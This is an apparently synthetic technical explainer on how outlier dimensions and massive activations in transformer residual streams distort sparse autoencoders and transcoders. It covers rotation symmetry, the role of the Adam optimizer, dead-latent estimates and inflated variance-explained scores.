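# How outlier dimensions in the residual stream affect sparse autoencoders and transcoders

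## Outlier dimensions and sparse autoencoders: the basic terms

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical role. Transcoders and crosscoders share this design, but a transcoder predicts the output of one part of a model from that part's input, and a crosscoder uses a single dictionary for several layers or models.

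In many transformer language models, a few dimensions of each activation vector have values far larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of ten thousand. These are called outlier dimensions. A sparse dictionary that has to reproduce the vectors must reproduce these large values too. Researchers have traced several defects of sparse dictionaries to outlier dimensions: entries that never activate, entries that are almost always active, entries that differ between training runs, and inflated accuracy scores.

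### The residual stream and its coordinates

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The vector starts out as an entry in a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update from a normalized copy and adds it on. For a vector h with d entries, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step at block i as

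hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

The running sum is called the residual stream. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. Because blocks only add to the stream, a large value that one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative.

The d entries of the vector are its coordinates, and together they form the coordinate basis. The literature also calls them channels, dimensions, neurons and, confusingly, features. Most interpretability work starts from the assumption that single coordinates mean little and that the model's features are directions, each a particular mixture of coordinates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, put the assumption as an equation:

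x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is an activation vector, b is a fixed vector, dᵢ is the unit direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the given token. There can be more features than coordinates because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and features interfere little with each other if only a few are active at a time. This arrangement is called superposition. Bricken and colleagues tested the idea on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer rather than on a residual stream, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

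If features are directions in this sense, there is no obvious reason for a feature to lie along a coordinate axis, since the axes are only d of infinitely many directions. Outlier dimensions don't easily fit this view, because they are single coordinates that behave differently from all the others.

### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns the equation above into something trainable. In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, with φ for the nonlinearity, the encoder and decoder are

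z = φ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b

The vector z has n entries, called latents, where n is larger than d. Most latents are zero on any given token. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines the tokens that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. The autoencoder subtracts the bias b from the input before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so b can represent anything that all tokens have in common without using a latent.

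Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens. Because the error is squared, large coordinates strongly influence the loss. A 1% error on a coordinate with value 2,000 adds 20² = 400 to a token's squared error, whereas reconstructing a coordinate of 0.2 as zero adds 0.04.

The common architectures differ in how they make z sparse, which squared error alone would not do. The oldest uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, the sum of all latent activations times a constant. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue that this L1 penalty also shrinks activations that ought to stay large. They use TopK instead, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the others. The loss is then just squared error, so nothing penalizes how strongly the latents fire. BatchTopK,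 a 2024 variant by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the largest k × B activations across a batch of B tokens, so one token may use more than k latents and another fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it, which also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

The usual score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

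FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E an average over tokens. Gao and colleagues normalize their errors in the same way, against a baseline that always predicts the mean. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than the baseline. Many papers report 1 − FVU as "variance explained". The denominator is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, so a coordinate with a very large variance can make up nearly all of it. A coordinate that is large but constant adds almost nothing, because the mean has already come off.

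### Constant offsets and massive activations

That last difference matters because "outlier" covers two patterns. A coordinate with a constant offset is large on nearly every token. A massive activation is an enormous value on a few tokens, often only the first, in a coordinate that is otherwise ordinary. The table shows an invented example with five tokens and four coordinates. Coordinate 1 has a constant offset, coordinate 2 has a massive activation on the first token, and coordinates 3 and 4 are ordinary.

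| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 51 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 49 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fourth | 49 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Fifth | 51 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.8 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Coordinate 1 has the largest mean but the same variance as the ordinary coordinates, so subtracting 50 from it leaves nothing unusual. Coordinate 2 accounts for 1,600 of the total variance of 1,602.4, or 99.85%, and subtracting its mean does not change that. In this example, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the centered activations vary most, is the axis of coordinate 2. A dictionary that reproduced coordinate 2 exactly and returned only the mean for each of the other three would have an FVU of 0.0015.

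The spike raises the mean to 20 only because it falls on one token in five. A spike of height M on a fraction p of tokens has mean pM and variance p(1 − p)M², so a spike of 2,000 on one token in a thousand has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 63. The two patterns are easier to tell apart in longer texts, where the spike falls on a smaller share of tokens. Dropping the first token also distinguishes them, since coordinate 2 is then near zero while coordinate 1 still averages 50.

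Real models show both. Simon and colleagues found constant offsets in two protein models, ESM3 and AlphaFold3, where a few coordinates tower over the rest on every input. In AlphaFold3 the norm of the activation mean is about 15 times the norm of the per-coordinate standard deviations. In GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, the same ratio is below 1 and no coordinate dominates in this way. Yet Delisle and Tan, who also trained dictionaries on GPT-2, found 97% of the variance at a middle layer along PC1. A model can be nearly free of one problem and have the other badly. (The two measurements do not use quite the same vectors. Simon and colleagues first normalized every token to a common scale, which cuts a first-token spike down to size.)

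### How researchers found the outliers

The first detailed accounts date from 2021 and concern models now of historical interest. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, and several of its relatives. BERT ends each layer with a normalization step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. They searched for coordinates where both the scale and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. In BERT-base they found two, numbers 308 and 381, where up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values. We would expect this if the outliers come partly from a bias, which adds the same amount to every token.

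These coordinates affected the models' performance. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, zeroing the scale and bias of the coordinate whose removal did the most damage (24 parameters in all) raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23, while zeroing those of an ordinary coordinate raised it to 2.03 on average. Kovaleva and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2.

Linguists were using cosine similarity to compare word representations, and by that measure random words in the late layers of transformers looked almost identical. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the similarity into one term per coordinate and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" produced most of it. The most extreme case was the language model XLNet, where coordinate 667 of the final layer had a mean of 180, compared with an average of −0.084 for the other coordinates.

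They also distinguished a coordinate with a large constant value, which raises every similarity equally, from one with a mean near zero and a huge variance, which determines which pairs come out as similar. Coordinate 667 did both. When they removed it, similarity over the remaining 767 coordinates explained under 3% of the original variation between pairs, and subtracting the mean did not fix the problem. So a coordinate with a large mean can also have a large variance.

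Engineers ran into outliers next, when they tried to store models in fewer bits. Eight-bit storage divides the range between the largest negative and positive values into about 250 steps, so one huge value widens every step. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. At 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values per sequence, all in six coordinates. Spikes on one or two tokens could not produce that many, because six coordinates on two tokens, over a few dozen layers, would give only a few hundred. They also state that the outliers occur at almost all positions in the sequence.

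Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Roughly, they count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. Their main example was LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, where massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533. In one hidden state, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In this model, massive activations occur only on the first token of the text and on the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

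They report that the values are nearly constant from one text to the next at the position where the spike occurs. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Within a single text, however, the same coordinate drops from thousands at the first token to almost nothing at its neighbours, and a dictionary is trained on all of those tokens together.

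Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether massive activations were the same as the outliers described by Dettmers and colleagues by applying the older criteria to LLaMA2-7B and 13B. They found 10 and 25 outlier coordinates, respectively, none of which carried massive activations. This result partly follows from the definitions, since a coordinate that is large on only two tokens in 4,096 cannot pass a threshold of 6%. Still, it shows that both patterns can occur in the same model, in different coordinates.

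Later papers often blur the distinction between offsets and spikes. Simon and colleagues, who separate the two carefully, cite Dettmers and colleagues as an example of outliers that belong to individual tokens, although Dettmers and colleagues report that nearly all tokens have them. Vemula defines massive activations as values that concentrate on the first token. But in his baseline, a standard 290-million-parameter transformer, the main outlier is only 1.01 times as large on the first token as on tokens in general, so it looks more like a constant offset than a massive activation. Readers should therefore check which tokens an author measured before relying on the label.

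### How a model writes a massive activation

Massive activations appear abruptly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues followed the largest coordinates through Llama and Qwen models and saw them rise sharply in one or two early blocks, stay roughly level through the middle blocks, and fall near the end, where late blocks add values of the same size and opposite sign. The middle blocks contribute amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. In LLaMA2-7B, the rise happens at block 4 of 64, the feed-forward half of layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already seen massive activations first appear at that layer, but did not know which half produced them.

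The feed-forward block of a Llama-style model computes

F(h) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

It projects the normalized vector h in two ways, passes one projection through a smooth gate called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and maps the product back to the stream. On the tokens that spike, the gate lets its input through almost unchanged, so the output is a sum of products of two projections of h. In the coordinates that spike, one term outweighs all the others, and the output in coordinate k is close to

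λₖ (s · h)²

with s a fixed direction and λₖ a very large number. The square means that doubling the alignment between h and s makes the output four times as large. The direction s is nearly the same for all the spiking coordinates of a model, and so they rise together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. Most tokens have almost no component along s, and for them nothing happens.

The first token does have one, whatever word it is. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, and each attention block acts on it as a fixed linear map that moves its vector towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in the first position, at least 98.4% of the entries spiked in each of the seven models they tested. Periods and line breaks spike for a similar reason, since early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

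Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give a narrower account of the trigger. They find that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether the block writes a massive activation. Once that coordinate passes a certain value, the block's output approaches a quadratic mixture of a few columns of W_down, which already have the shape of the massive activation. If both accounts hold for the same model, the direction s must lie close to a coordinate axis, at least as far as the trigger is concerned. The optimizer is one possible reason that training produces such weights.

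Once in the stream, the spike affects attention. RMSNorm divides each vector by its norm, which leaves a spike token with a few moderate entries in the spiking coordinates and almost nothing elsewhere. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector for every spike token, whatever word it came from. Attention heads can learn to put most of their weight on tokens with this vector. Researchers call a token that collects attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink. Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one. When no other token is relevant, the head can put its weight on a sink token, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

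Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link by intervention. In LLaMA3 8B, they deleted only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token's norm, normally about a hundred times that of the other tokens, then stayed within twice theirs. The share of heads that used it as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the spike in norm builds up in more than one stage, and removing it requires deleting all of them.

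In models of this kind, then, the sinks depend on the spikes, but this need not be true of every transformer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalization. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and scored 46.0% on their measure of attention sinks. Adding a normalization at the output of each block reduced the largest activation to 520 but left the sink score at 44.7%. Replacing the norm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately gave a largest activation of 153 and a sink score of 61.0%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly differed between the three. Removing the spikes from a trained model whose sinks depend on them therefore removes the sinks, but a model trained with different normalization forms sinks in another way. How much massive activations affect a dictionary thus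 depends partly on where the model's designers put the normalization.

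## Theory: should dictionary features line up with the coordinates?

Neither the transformer's architecture nor the dictionary's training objective gives a reason to expect dictionary features to line up with the residual stream's coordinates, because both work equally well in any rotated set of axes. Outlier dimensions are single coordinates, but they don't show that coordinates in general carry meaning. If learned features do line up with coordinates, the cause must be the data or some other part of the training procedure.

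### Rotating a transformer

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q (QᵀQ = I), which changes a vector's entries but preserves lengths and angles. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (*SliceGPT*, 2024) proved that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream and adjust the weights so that the output stays exactly the same. For column vectors, the proof is as follows.

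1. Replace every embedding e by Qe, so that the stream starts at Qh instead of h.
2. Because ‖Qh‖ = ‖h‖, normalization commutes with the rotation: RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h).
3. Replace every matrix A that reads from the stream by AQᵀ. Then AQᵀ Q RMSNorm(h) = A RMSNorm(h), and the block works with the same numbers as before.
4. Replace every matrix B that writes to the stream by QB, and rotate any output bias too. The block now adds QF(h), which gives Qh + QF(h) = Q(h + F(h)).
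5. Continue to the last layer. The matrix that turns the stream into token scores also reads from the stream, so it cancels Q like the others.

The rotation cancels before the vector reaches the nonlinear parts of a block, so those parts need no special property. The same Q must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, so *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, treats the rotation as a symmetry of the whole network.

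Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has the value 2,600 and the others are near zero. A random rotation spreads that value over all the coordinates, giving each a magnitude of about 2,600/√4,096 ≈ 41, without changing the model's predictions. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to remove outliers before storing a model's numbers in four bits.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) makes the argument for any invertible linear map. That is too broad for a model with normalization, because a map that distorts lengths does not commute with RMSNorm, but the conclusion still holds for rotations. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged if there is reason to expect its directions to differ from random ones, and by this argument the residual stream should not have a privileged basis.

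### Exceptions to the symmetry

Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of each vector's entries from every entry. This is multiplication by M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of all ones, and only rotations that keep the all-ones direction in place commute with it. This restriction matters little here because the all-ones direction is equally far from every coordinate axis. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the separate subtraction step by multiplying M into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

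Learned gains are a more serious exception because they single out coordinates. Both normalizations usually end by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned number, as in the general form in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). *DartQuant* (2025) therefore allows the rotation only when there is no such rescaling, and notes that the gains can usually be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. If a block applies a matrix A to g ⊙ RMSNorm(h), then applying A diag(g) to RMSNorm(h) gives the same result without separate gains.

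Normalization gains can be absorbed into the next matrix only if they act on the copy of the stream that a block reads. BERT normalizes the running sum, so its gains rescale everything in the stream. A gain applied to a block's output, just before the output is added to the stream, also stays tied to the coordinates, because moving it into the next matrix would rescale what was already in the stream. Even gains that can be absorbed after training were separate parameters during training, and could have influenced which coordinates became outliers.

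Finite precision is the remaining exception, because rounding errors depend on the size of each entry. To measure the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with a single shared gain and no mean subtraction, then randomly rotated its weights. The rotations made the test loss slightly worse on average, but by far less than the difference between two training seeds. Rounding matters much more at four or eight bits per number.

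### The same proof for the dictionary

Write W for the encoder matrix and D for the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. Now replace each activation x by Qx, and change the dictionary to match:

W → WQᵀ, D → QD, b → Qb, with b_enc unchanged.

The encoder then computes

WQᵀ(Qx − Qb) + b_enc = W(x − b) + b_enc,

exactly what it computed before. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK depend only on these values, so every token activates the same latents with the same strengths. The reconstruction becomes QDz + Qb = Qx̂, and its squared error is ‖Qx − Qx̂‖² = ‖x − x̂‖². The L1 penalty depends only on z, and decoder directions of unit length keep that length.

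Every dictionary for the original activations thus has a counterpart for the rotated ones with the same loss. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) contains an earlier version of this result for linear autoencoders, where the input and output can change coordinates separately. They can in a transcoder too. The output can only be rotated, because the loss measures error there, but the input can undergo any invertible change of coordinates, because the encoder can compensate for it.

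The usual measures of outlier problems do not depend on the axes either. Outlier severity, γ, is the norm of the activation mean divided by the norm of the per-coordinate standard deviations. Rotation preserves both the norm of the mean and the total variance, which is the square of the second norm, so γ does not change. PC1's share of the variance and the FVU also stay the same. A constant offset spread evenly over a thousand coordinates would therefore be as much of a problem for the objective as an offset of the same length in one coordinate.

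Rotating the latents is different from rotating the activation space. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that in a linear autoencoder with orthonormal decoder directions, replacing D by DQ and z by Qᵀz leaves every reconstruction unchanged but changes what each latent represents. Individual latents would therefore have no definite meaning unless something fixed their basis. A sparsity rule does this, because a sparse vector generally stops being sparse when rotated, but it doesn't fix a basis for the activation space.

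*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, applied the idea to separately trained models. A dictionary trained on one copy of the small language model Pythia-70M reconstructed the activations of another copy worse than a constant vector would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, the dictionary's explained variance on the second copy came within 0.025 of its explained variance on the first.

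McCann concludes that the copies differ by a uniformly random rotation, because the fitted matrix is as far from the identity as such a rotation should be and has a similar spread of eigenvalues. But a random reshuffling of the coordinates with some signs flipped would be about as far from the identity, with eigenvalues spread almost as evenly, and it would be compatible with features that lie on coordinates. By the proof above, the decoder directions should also have rotated along with the activations, yet those from the two copies matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. Something else, perhaps a shared starting point for the two dictionaries, must account for that match.

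### Steps that break the symmetry

Even if the objective has no preferred axes, the training procedure could favour some and produce aligned features. Plain gradient descent doesn't favour any if the initial weights don't. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) restates the result that, for any network with a fully connected input layer, training by gradient descent is rotation invariant when the initial input weights are drawn from a rotation-invariant distribution, such as a Gaussian. The table shows which common steps in training a dictionary preserve this invariance.

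| Step | Rotations that commute with it |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the activation mean | All |
| Dividing all activations by one number | All |
| Removing PC1, or whitening | All, because the principal components rotate with the data |
| LayerNorm on each token, without gains | Those that keep the all-ones direction |
| Standardizing each coordinate | In general, only reorderings and sign flips |
| Gaussian initial weights | All |
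| Uniform initial weights | Only reorderings and sign flips |
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | All |
| Adam | Only reorderings and sign flips |

Uniform initialization probably doesn't bias features toward the coordinate axes. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, draws its initial decoder entries uniformly from a fixed interval, then rescales each direction to unit length. The interval limits the size of each entry, so the initial directions are, if anything, slightly less likely to lie near an axis than directions drawn evenly from the sphere.

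Standardization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σₖ. In terms of the original activations, the squared error becomes Σₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)²/σₖ², so errors count for less on high-variance coordinates and more on low-variance ones. The result depends on the axes. Coordinates 2 and 3 from the invented example in the previous section are uncorrelated and have variances of 1,600 and 0.8. Standardizing gives each a variance of 1, so neither dominates. But if we first rotate the pair by 45°, both new coordinates have a variance of 800.4 and their correlation is 0.999. Standardizing doesn't change that correlation, so 99.95% of the pair's variance still lies along one direction. Standardization therefore deals with a dominant direction only when that direction is close to a coordinate axis. Its effect on trained dictionaries has to be measured.

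Adam is the usual optimizer for language models and for dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues, Delisle and Tan, and the *Gemma Scope* project all used it. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. If the gradient is (3, 4), the first Adam step points along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step points along the gradient. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this difference to squaring gradients entry by entry, which does not commute with rotation.

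Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two models in each pair continued to compute the same function under gradient descent, up to rounding, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space.

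In a dictionary, the gradient for the weight between latent i and coordinate k is proportional to xₖ − bₖ. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights attached to an outlier coordinate much further than the others. Adam largely evens out this difference, which makes learning depend on the choice of coordinates. It may also tilt the finished decoder directions towards the axes, but this is only a conjecture. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) leaves open how Adam-type optimizers handle sparse features that are not aligned with the coordinates.

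*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compares the two optimizers on an autoencoder without a separate decoder. Over 24 runs, Adam reached a loss up to nearly 50% lower, with features of comparable quality. But loss and the accuracy of probes (simple classifiers trained on the latents) do not show whether the weights line up with the coordinates. A direct test would be to train one dictionary on x and another on Qx, both with Adam and from matching initial weights. The second dictionary's weights would line up with the rotated original axes if the alignment comes from the data, and with the new coordinate axes if Adam creates it.

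### MLP hidden units are different

Hidden units of an MLP do have a reason to be special, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45° first, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The order of the two operations matters, so adjusting the surrounding matrices can't in general compensate for a rotation of the hidden units. Singh proves, in the setting of optimizers, that a function that acts on each entry separately commutes with all rotations only if it is linear.

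A feature that coincides with one hidden unit can have its own threshold, free of interference from other features. Training may therefore favor putting features on single units, though superposition may still work better if there are more useful features than units. The standard residual stream, by contrast, has no entrywise nonlinearity.

### Three claims about alignment

When researchers say that the residual stream has a privileged basis, they may mean any of three things:

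- Activation statistics depend on the coordinates.
- The outlier direction lies on a few coordinates.
- Ordinary features, those unrelated to the outliers, lie on coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues measure the kurtosis of the activations, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and is 3 for a Gaussian. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has entries that look like independent Gaussian draws. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the entries of an activation vector would be sums of such draws, and their kurtosis would be about 3. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis well above 3, and randomly rotating them lowered it to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis of 3 would not prove that features point in random directions, since features with Gaussian strengths could lie on the coordinates and give the same value.

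A few unusual coordinates are enough to produce high kurtosis. If one coordinate holds nearly all of a d-dimensional vector's length, the kurtosis of its entries is close to d, regardless of the other d − 1 coordinates. High kurtosis alone therefore implies only that the dictionary's bias or some of its decoder vectors must put weight on the unusual coordinates.

If an outlier direction lies on a few coordinates, the latents that rebuild it should have large entries in those coordinates. If several coordinates spike together in fixed ratios, a latent that captured the whole spike would have entries in the same ratios. A constant offset is an exception, since the bias can absorb it. Delisle and Tan found that 38 to 106 latents in each of their dictionaries, or about 1% of those that ever fire, are partly aligned with PC1 and rebuild it together. They call these latents tiles. At most two latents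 per dictionary had 60% or more of their squared length along PC1. In GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, a tile has at least 1% of its squared length along PC1, compared with 0.13% on average for a random direction. A tile can therefore have up to 99% of its squared length in other directions.

If ordinary features lie on coordinates, one or a few large entries should dominate most decoder vectors, including those of latents that have nothing to do with the outliers. This does not follow from the other two claims, as a simple construction shows. Let

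x = s(x) M e₁ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) rᵢ

where e₁ is the first coordinate axis, M is very large, s(x) is 1 on a few tokens and 0 on the rest, and the rᵢ are random unit directions. The statistics of x depend strongly on the coordinates, and the outlier lies on exactly one of them. Yet a dictionary that recovered every feature perfectly would have a single decoder vector on an axis. All its other decoder vectors would have entries of about 1/√d in every coordinate.

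The three claims could still have a common cause. If Adam produces the outliers in a language model, it also updates all the other weights, and it might push ordinary features towards the axes in the same way. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus leave the dictionary test to future work but mention unpublished early evidence that learned features align with the outlier coordinates. That would support the claim about the outlier direction, but the claim that features lie on the remaining coordinates would need separate evidence.

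Dictionary features may not align with individual MLP hidden units, even though theory gives a reason to expect it. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a dictionary for the hidden units of a one-layer model. The units were a privileged basis, as measured by kurtosis, but a single unit accounted well for only 4% of the decoder vectors. Another 4% required two to ten units, and the remaining 92% were spread over many.

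## Theory: how a large mean and one dominant direction distort training and scores

A dictionary's training objective does not depend on the choice of axes, so the harm an outlier does depends on two ratios, regardless of direction. The first is the length of the mean activation relative to the spread of activations around it. The second is the spread along the first principal component (PC1) relative to the total spread. A large mean leaves many latents dead before training begins. A dominant PC1 gives the training objective many equally good solutions and inflates the usual score.

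### A large mean and dead latents

A latent that never activates gets no gradient on its own encoder weights, so one that starts dead tends to stay dead for a long time. Simon and colleagues therefore calculate how many start that way. Before training, the biases are zero and each latent's encoder direction w is a random unit vector. The latent's pre-activation, its value before the nonlinearity, splits into two parts:

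w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The first part, the shift, is the same on every token, and the second part, the signal, varies.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate averages 960 and the others average zero. The norm of the mean is 960 and the norm of the standard deviations is √4,096 = 64, so outlier severity γ is 960/64 = 15. A random unit vector has entries of about 1/64, so shifts vary between latents with a standard deviation that is also 960/64 = 15. Each latent's signal has a standard deviation of only 1. A latent with a shift of −10 therefore activates only when its signal is more than ten standard deviations above average, and a latent with a shift of +10 is active on practically every token.

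The general calculation has four steps.

1. The projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector of length L is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation L/√d. Shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d.
2. The squared length of x − μ averages ‖σ‖², where σ is the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. Signals therefore have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability of a value below its argument. Among N independent tokens, we expect just one signal more than C standard deviations above average, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.
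4. A ReLU latent is dead if even that signal cannot lift it above zero, which happens when its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts turns this threshold into −C/γ.

The expected share of dead latents is therefore

P(dead under ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The factor √d has cancelled, so the formula applies equally to a model with 384 coordinates and one with 4,096. The formula depends on μ only through its length, as the rotation argument implies.

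Under TopK a latent must also rank among the k largest of n on at least one token. When γ is large, the shifts differ between latents far more than any signal can make up for, and nearly the same k latents come out on top every time, namely those with the largest shifts. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. It lies t standard deviations above zero, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). A latent is dead if its shift falls short of the bar by more than its best signal can add:

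w·μ < t‖μ‖/√d − C‖σ‖/√d

Dividing by ‖μ‖/√d as before gives

P(dead under TopK) = Φ(t − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42, so the threshold in the invented model is 2.42 × 15 ≈ 36. The best signal adds about 4, so a latent needs a shift of at least 32 to reach the threshold, and fewer than 2% of latents have a shift that large.

| γ | C/γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
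| 3 | 1.42 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 98% |
| Infinite | 0 | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK column includes latents whose pre-activations are never positive. In the limit of a large mean, a ReLU latent is dead if its shift is negative, which happens half the time, and under TopK only the 64 latents best aligned with the mean remain active.

Widening the dictionary barely increases the number of latents that start alive. At γ = 15, about 130 of the 8,192 latents start alive. Making the dictionary sixteen times as large (n = 131,072) with the same k raises t to 3.30, and only about 170 latents start alive.

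Real activations only partly meet these formulas' assumptions. The TopK formula treats the bar as the same on every token, and it becomes tight only when γ is above about 3. At lower values, the signals change the latents' ranking from token to token, so more latents reach the top k at some point. Both formulas also assume that tokens are independent, which isn't true of tokens from the same text, but this matters little because C changes slowly with N. Increasing N from 10,000 tokens to a million raises C only from 3.72 to 4.75, which lowers the ReLU death rate from 40% to 38% at γ = 15.

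The assumption that signals are Gaussian matters more. If their distribution has heavy tails, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens is well above 4.26 standard deviations, and some latents that the formula counts as dead will still fire. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations. Replacing 4.26 with 8 at γ = 5 lowers the predicted ReLU death rate from 20% to about 5%. They therefore treat the ReLU formula as an upper bound on the death rate, although it closely matched the observed rates on artificial data with a controlled γ.

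The argument for mean-centering is that if the dictionary's bias b starts at μ instead of zero, the encoder receives x − μ and the shift disappears. This removes the cause of distortion that these formulas describe, but leaves a second one. Step 2 assumes that all latents have signals of similar size, which is false when most of the variance lies along a few directions.

### From a few spikes to a dominant direction

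In the invented example with five tokens, a single spike supplied nearly all the variance, but real texts are much longer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a lower bound for the activations of a single text. Let S be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The squared projections onto that direction then add up to S + αR, out of a total of S + R. The best single direction must do at least as well, so it holds a share of at least

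(S + αR) / (S + R)

Suppose the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, roughly the ratio in LLaMA3 8B, and that the others have no component along it. In a text of 128 tokens, S is 10,000 units and R is 127, so the share is at least 98.7%. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the bound drops to 71%. How much one direction dominates therefore depends on the length of the sampled texts as well as on the model.

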